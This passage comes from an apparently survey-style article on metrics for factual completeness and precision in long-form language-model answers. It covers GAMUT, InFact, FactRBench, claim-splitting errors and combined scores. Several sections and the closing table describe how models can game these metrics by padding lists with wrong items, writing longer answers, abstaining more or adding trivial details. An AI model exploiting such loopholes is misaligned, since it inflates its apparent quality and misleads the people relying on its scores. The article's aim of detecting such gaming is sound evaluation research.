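With six checks, an answer that meets four and omits two scores 0.67. If it contradicts one of those two instead of omitting it, it scores 0.29. For the first answer, guessing on one of the omitted checks raises the expected score only if the guess has more than about a 70% chance of being right, so the formula penalizes omissions without encouraging wild guesses.

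Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%. It omitted 29.2% of the required content and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 came third with 53.1%, omitting more (38.6%) but contradicting less (2.6%).

In its text-only version, GAMUT also drops the check for identifying the subject, because the question already names it and the credit would be trivial. But a claim outside the rubric doesn't affect the score, even if it is false, unless it contradicts a check. A model could therefore pass the list checks by naming as many dishes as possible, with no penalty for the wrong ones. To catch this, an evaluator would also need to report precision.

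### Rewarding specific answers

"Barack Obama was born in the United States" and "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" are both true, but the second is more informative. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) arranges the correct answers to a question in levels, with the most informative at level 1. A correct answer at level j scores 1/√j, a wrong answer scores −1, and an abstention scores 0. In the paper's example, naming the hospital scores 1, "Honolulu" scores 0.71, and "United States" scores 0.58.

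If a model is certain of the country and has a probability q of being right about the hospital, naming the hospital has an expected reward of 2q − 1. This exceeds the 0.58 for naming only the country only if q is above 0.79. Under factual precision, naming only the country would be better for any q below 1.

Cohen and colleagues first taught models to give a more informative answer when they were right and to abstain when they were wrong. They then trained the models with this reward. On GRANOLA QA, a dataset that lists answers at several levels of detail, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness score from 53.4% to 64.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the most informative answers gave an accuracy of 71.5% and an informativeness score of 58.0%.

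On other question sets, accuracy on attempted questions overstates the improvement. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, it rose from 28.9% to 61.7%, but accuracy on all questions fell from 28.9% to 21.5%. Training made the model's answers more specific, but the figures imply that it also cut the share of questions the model attempted to about 35%.

The reward may also encourage longer answers. In a sample of 200 of the trained models' mistakes, 13% were answers much longer than the original model's, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat longer answers as more informative. This is easy to learn from the training data, because when a question has several correct answers, the top-level answer is the complete list.

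This approach needs a set of levels for every question. Goren and colleagues' information measure needs only an estimate of how many people or things a claim fits, so it can compare unrelated claims. They also criticize the common practice of telling annotators to prefer more specific answers, because it doesn't account for their greater risk of error. But their measure gives the maximum score of 1 to any detail that is true of only one person, however trivial. The exact cost of Mary I's coronation robe would score higher than the fact that she was queen. CORE's surprisal weights have the same weakness.

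### Who decides what an answer should have said

The choice of reference can matter more than the choice of model. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FactRBench, a benchmark with two kinds of reference. The references for 649 prompts from real users are supported facts collected from answers by four large language models, while those for 447 Reddit questions are facts from popular human answers.

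| Model | Recall, model-written reference | Recall, Reddit reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.1% | 16.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.0% | 12.8% |

GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied the reference facts, so its 77.1% partly reflects agreement with itself. Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-7B supplied none, but their recall was still about four times as high with the model-written reference. The questions also differ, but these two models' precision changed by only about 7 points, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more likely reason is that language models tend to mention the same facts as each other and different facts from people.

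GAMUT may have a subtler form of this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and rubrics, which people then revised, and it also ranked first. Rescoring the answers with Claude as the judge gave the same ranking, which is good evidence that the original judge wasn't biased toward its own answers. But the rubrics may still list the facts Gemini is likely to mention. Samarinas and colleagues raise the same concern about using similar models to write the aspects and the answers.

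The closed-world problem from knowledge graphs also applies here. If the evaluator checks precision and recall against the same documents, as in *Beyond Precision*, a true fact missing from those documents doesn't increase recall and can also count as unsupported. Liu and colleagues limited the problem by removing questions with too many good answers, such as a request for Tokyo's ten best restaurants. This makes recall more meaningful but excludes many ordinary questions.

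Even with a long reference, recall can reward facts that don't answer the question. FactRBench includes a question about why the United States had no official language. Llama-3.1-70B replied that English was the language most people used but that the country had not made it official, and gave no reason. The answer scored 100% on precision and 33.7% on recall. The low recall reflects how much is missing, but the answer still covered a third of the reference without addressing the "why", presumably because the reference included background facts. Weighting reference facts by importance should help most in cases like this.

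### Errors in splitting and judging

Every step of these pipelines can introduce errors, beginning with the splitting of the answer into claims. Liu and colleagues found that splitters often lose a condition. From a statement about what would happen if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50% or more. When annotators restored the missing context to incomplete claims like this, 24.9% of the verdicts changed, and many claims that had passed now failed. VeriFact tries to repair such claims automatically, and also to add claims about causes or timing that the splitter missed. (The paper calls these "missing facts", but they are in the answer, so finding them improves the precision check and doesn't detect omissions.)

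In *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested automatic methods for scoring answers. They produced five versions of the reference answers to 100 questions, ranging from a faithful paraphrase to a version with many false details. A good metric should give lower scores as the damage increases. Direct ratings from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, had a correlation of −0.74 with the level of damage, where −1 would be perfect. The factual correctness score from the software package RAGAS, which compares claims in the answer with claims in the reference, tracked the damage better.

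The test covers only false details. None of the damaged versions was shorter, vaguer or padded with obvious claims, so a metric could do well on the test and still reward trivial answers. VITALERRORS tests for omissions, but not for vagueness or padding.

A technical failure can look like an omission. Santillana found that when requests to the claim extractor failed, the software could silently record zero claims, which lowered recall and for a time reversed a ranking. Similar failures might have affected another of the study's results. When the prompt asked models to state every fact they could, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and grok-4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27 while its precision stayed at 0.88. Santillana concludes that better prompting doesn't fix low coverage, but such a large drop after a request for more detail is strange enough that someone should read the answers before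 accepting that conclusion.

### One number or two

A combined score is convenient for ranking models and necessary for training, which maximizes a single number, but it can hide large differences in precision and recall. In *Beyond Precision*, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had nearly equal F1 scores on LongFact (30.7% and 30.4%), although Gemini's recall was about 10 points higher and its precision about 8 points lower. Somebody drafting a reading list might prefer Gemini for its higher recall, while Qwen's higher precision might matter more to somebody who can't check the claims.

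Whether an omission or a false statement is worse depends on how the text will be used. Dejl, Barry and colleagues, in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, argue that in sensitive fields an omission can be as harmful as a false statement. Any single score requires the relative weight of the two errors to be chosen in advance, through β in ICAT or the penalty for contradictions in GAMUT.

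It is therefore better to publish precision and coverage separately, along with the number of claims per answer, which shows whether a model gained coverage by choosing better facts or by writing far more of them. A developer who needs one number for training can still combine the scores, but should also track them separately.

None of these measures detects every failure, so a sensible evaluation would combine at least two that fail in different ways.

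| Measure | Failure it detects | Cheap way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against reference facts | Leaving out expected facts | Write at great length |
| Importance-weighted recall | Covering only minor facts | State central facts that the question already implies |
| Precision on vital claims | Errors in the key information | Make no vital claims |
| Aspect coverage (ICAT) | Ignoring one side of a question | Write one thin sentence per aspect |
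| Tiered rubric (GAMUT) | Missing or contradicting required content | List many options, including wrong ones |
| Answer levels (*InFact*) | Correct but vague answers | Give longer answers |
| Number of entities a claim fits | Claims that are true of almost anyone | Add rare but trivial details |
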